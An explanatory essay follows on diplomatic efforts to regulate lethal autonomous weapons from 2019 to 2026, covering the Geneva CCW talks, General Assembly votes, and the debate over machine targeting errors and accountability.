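Bergstrom (2019) pointed out in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* that the list of banned or regulated weapons had grown steadily for 150 years. The American delegation did not change its position. When 91 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November, the United States was mostly silent and Russia dominated the discussions, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). The Americans may have had little reason to speak while Russia was objecting. Wareham recorded that Ireland, Italy and Switzerland spoke in favour of a political declaration, but Russia and the United States opposed both political and legal measures.

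The meeting ended with an agreement to extend the GGE for two years, with ten days of talks in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The group was to recommend, by consensus, how to clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for these weapons. Human Rights Watch called this a vague objective that fell far short of what was needed. The vagueness probably made agreement possible. A "framework" could mean a treaty, a declaration or a restatement of existing law, so each government could agree to work on one without giving up its position.

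The first sessions were due in June and August 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the timetable. The parties had also set themselves an informal deadline, because the next Review Conference, at the end of 2021, would have to decide what to do with any recommendations from the group.

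## 2021 to 2026: machine error, accountability and the move to draft rules

In 2021 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, released *Known Unknowns*, a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Atherton covered it the same day in the Popular Science article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. Atherton argued that an army using autonomous weapons has to accept that they will make mistakes, without knowing in advance what the mistakes will be.

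### How a machine's error reaches people

Developers typically train a target-recognition program by giving it many labelled images and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. It may then do very well on new, similar images. But the program has learned whatever distinguished the training images, which may include the light or the background, and both can change in battle. Atherton's example was a camera trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. A program shown something unfamiliar does not necessarily stop, and may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

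Atherton also described an October 2020 presentation in which a military sensor company demonstrated its targeting software on video. An executive boasted that the algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but in the same video the software marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. A weapon with that fault might waste ammunition on trees, or it might shoot people. One sales video doesn't show how often such errors happen, and image recognition has improved a lot since. But the company presumably chose the footage to impress buyers, and nobody in the parking lot seems to have been trying to fool the camera.

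In war, people will try to fool machines by feeding them false or misleading data, which is known as spoofing. One method is to alter an object. Atherton described researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, which led a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm identified the apple as an iPod. A robot clearing a street of explosives might pass over a bomb labelled "soccer ball". An enemy can also send a false signal, such as using a phone tower to give a scout robot the wrong location so that it marks the wrong street as safe. Soldiers fall for decoys too, but few would fall for the soccer ball label, so they may not think to guard against it.

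The error can then spread to people who never saw the original data. Holland Michel gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers act on the rating, and in a fast-moving fight they may have no time to check it. Maaike Verbruggen, a doctoral researcher in Brussels, told Atherton that soldiers can hardly judge a machine's recommendation without knowing how the machine reached it. They often do not know this when the machine uses deep learning, the kind of AI behind most image recognition.

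People decide whether to attack in Holland Michel's example, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty confined to weapons that select and attack targets on their own would probably not cover it, yet human control is of little use if the people's only information comes from the machine. Armies already rely on machine assessments on a large scale. American forces used a chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

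### Who answers for an error nobody foresaw

Atherton contrasted errors found in testing with errors that testing misses. Soldiers who know that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in a test, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

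Atherton wrote that soldiers who trust a machine must still obey the laws of war. But a criminal conviction usually requires proof that the accused intended the harm or knowingly risked it. In the radiator case, the commander may have used an approved weapon as instructed. The testers may have run every test they knew of, but neither they nor the programmers thought of radiators. The GGE affirmed in 2018 that humans remain responsible for these weapons. Holland Michel asked how anyone could apply such a principle when a weapon has "unknown failure points that nobody could have anticipated".

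Atherton's article does not discuss some possible answers. A state can pay compensation even if nobody has committed a crime, much as a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product that it made with care. An officer who cannot predict a particular error may still know that errors are likely, so sending the machine into a crowded street could be reckless. Armies can also limit the damage from errors they cannot foresee. According to Just Security, the GGE has agreed on non-binding measures to do this, such as building weapons that deactivate themselves and limiting how many attacks they can make without human involvement.

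Atherton also considered weapons that would attack only other machines. Holland Michel replied that incomplete data about a building could still lead such a weapon to target people. So a weapon designed to comply with the campaigners' proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still violate it by mistake. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, seems to have had this problem in mind in November 2026 when he called for a ban on weapons that target people by design or in practice.

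*Known Unknowns* was meant to help policymakers. Atherton's article mentioned that governments were working on rules, but it did not discuss the Geneva talks or take a position on a treaty. Atherton wrote that honesty about data errors was essential if the machines were to "deliver on their promise of limiting harm", a view compatible with either regulating the weapons or banning some of them.

### The New Lines interview and Atherton's later work

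In November 2021, days after a drone attack on Iraq's prime minister, Atherton talked about drones and future wars with Faisal Al Yafai of New Lines magazine. The interview's page, *The Wars Over the Horizon*, opens with an unattributed remark that nineteen-year-olds with a few months' training make errors in war all the time, but that society and the law understand those errors and armies have procedures for them, whereas "It's very hard to court-martial an algorithm." The speaker is probably Atherton, who was the guest, but could be Al Yafai.

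The line is a little unfair, since armies try the person who fired a rifle and could also try the person who sent out the robot. The remark about familiar errors is stronger. Officers know from long experience how frightened teenagers behave under fire, and they train and supervise them accordingly. They have no such experience with an algorithm, and a software update could make whatever they learn about it obsolete.

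Atherton is not known to have written about the Geneva talks after this interview. The Daily Beast's author page lists later pieces on farming drones, power for a moon base, fusion and deep-sea robots, and one on the military's growing use of AI. Atherton joined the Center for International Policy in November 2023 and may have written or edited articles on the talks there, but none are known.

### The failed conference and the General Assembly

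A month after the interview, on 17 December 2021, the CCW's Sixth Review Conference ended without agreement on binding rules. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, writes that the GGE had reportedly made significant progress that year towards outlining a protocol, but that Russia and other opponents stopped it from submitting a report. The conference gave the group only ten days in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

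Klare also reported that the United States and Russia favoured a code of conduct over a treaty. In 2018 the United States had said it was premature to negotiate even a code. The change may have been a real concession, or the United States may have come to see a code as an easy way to avoid a treaty.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in a joint statement at the end of the conference that they were willing to consider a treaty outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly was one obvious place to pursue it, because the Assembly decides by vote. Opponents of nuclear weapons had obtained a ban treaty there in 2017, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

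In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution confirmed that the weapons must comply with the laws of war, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). A year later 166 countries voted for a second resolution, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. It led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The resolutions are not binding, and until 2026 they encouraged the Geneva talks without trying to replace them. The votes showed that few governments were willing to vote against regulation in public.

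In Geneva, the CCW's parties agreed in late 2023 to give the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could end up in a treaty or in a voluntary declaration. Governments could therefore start drafting rules without first settling whether those rules would be binding, a question they had disagreed on since at least 2018.

On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the group that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. The list in Moyes (2025), *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, includes sixteen members of NATO. France was among them, although in 2018 it had explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. Three of the 42 (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) were only observers.

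The United Kingdom did not join the statement. In May 2025 it had helped lead another one, which called the CCW the world's best chance of progress. Richard Moyes, writing for the campaign group Article 36, thought the purpose of the May statement was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. He also noted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. He thought Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations, or insist on negotiating "something other than a legal instrument".

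### The September 2026 report

The GGE finished its work early on 5 September 2026. Its final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, five more than they needed to call a conference on a new protocol.

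The United States and Russia had insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The final text drops references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the laws of war, whereas the earlier draft covered international law as a whole, including human rights law, which also applies in peacetime.

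Several of these provisions addressed problems Atherton had described in 2021. Errors in training data arise during design and development. A rule on predictability would have discouraged armies from using weapons whose failures nobody could foresee. Traceability would have helped investigators find out why a machine mistook radiators for people.

NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, summarised the Washington Post's account of the session, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats worked through the text for about fifteen hours, in private and with the cameras off. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and the changes came too quickly for smaller delegations to follow. One change removed a requirement that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. That rule might have helped with errors like the one in Holland Michel's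 drone example, but only if the soldiers had time to check the target and had information from a source other than the drone.

Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. A strict rule on predictability could prohibit a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier but makes them in odd ways, which is one reason to object to such a rule. This justifies careful wording, but it hardly explains why the text could not mention reliability at all.

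### The decision of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the GGE's text. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) reports that in October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of thirty days over two years.

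On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An "instrument" need not be a treaty, so the vote overstates support for binding rules. A better measure is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference.

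The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the weaker and weaker versions that the majority then offered. The "protocol" became an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

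At about two on Saturday morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the latter phrase is almost the same as one in the CCW's full title. Both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the talks ended after four.

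The new rules are due within two years, and the parties left open whether they will be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" in a Reuters report carried by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, wrote that the conference had failed to launch negotiations on legal rules.

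Both descriptions are defensible. The group has moved, though very slowly, from elaborating "possible measures" in 2022 to formulating "elements of an instrument" from 2024, and then to elaborating the instrument itself. A stronger mandate would not have removed the main obstacle, which is that Russia or the United States could block the finished protocol. But governments may now spend much of the two years arguing about what kind of document they are writing.

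### Where the main parties stand

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol, and open-ended discussions to negotiations. It still considers the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague for a binding rule. According to Just Security, several major military powers are also not convinced that existing law is inadequate, and do not want to restrict technology that could give them a military advantage or even reduce harm to civilians. In June 2026 the president gave the Pentagon ninety days to update Directive 3000.09. Rewriting its own rules gives the US government another reason to avoid fixed wording in Geneva, though American officials have not said it influenced them.

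Russia also wants discussions and voluntary guidelines. Its delegation has given little public explanation of its latest objections, and its mission in Geneva did not respond when Løvold asked about Schialer's proposal. The delegation's head reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That may be true, but it also spared the delegation from defending the position. Russia had earlier argued that the weapons did not exist yet and that existing law was sufficient. The first argument is hard to maintain now that, as Reuters reported, alarm is growing over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

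China's position is harder to establish. In 2018 it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed China among the countries that had consistently resisted a binding instrument while investing in military AI. But China was not one of the five countries that voted against the October 2026 resolution, and neither Reuters nor Løvold names it among the governments that weakened the November text. It may be content to leave the objections to Russia and the United States, but it is not known to have explained its reasons in 2026.

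Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol within a year. Before the conference, it said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said afterwards that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. The governments that support a treaty accepted the weaker mandate anyway, and the campaign now has to decide whether to work with the resulting process.

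The alternative is to negotiate in the General Assembly or in a separate conference, where no single state could block a treaty. Just Security warns that not every government would take part, so NATO members could end up under different rules, which would complicate joint operations. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to take that route.
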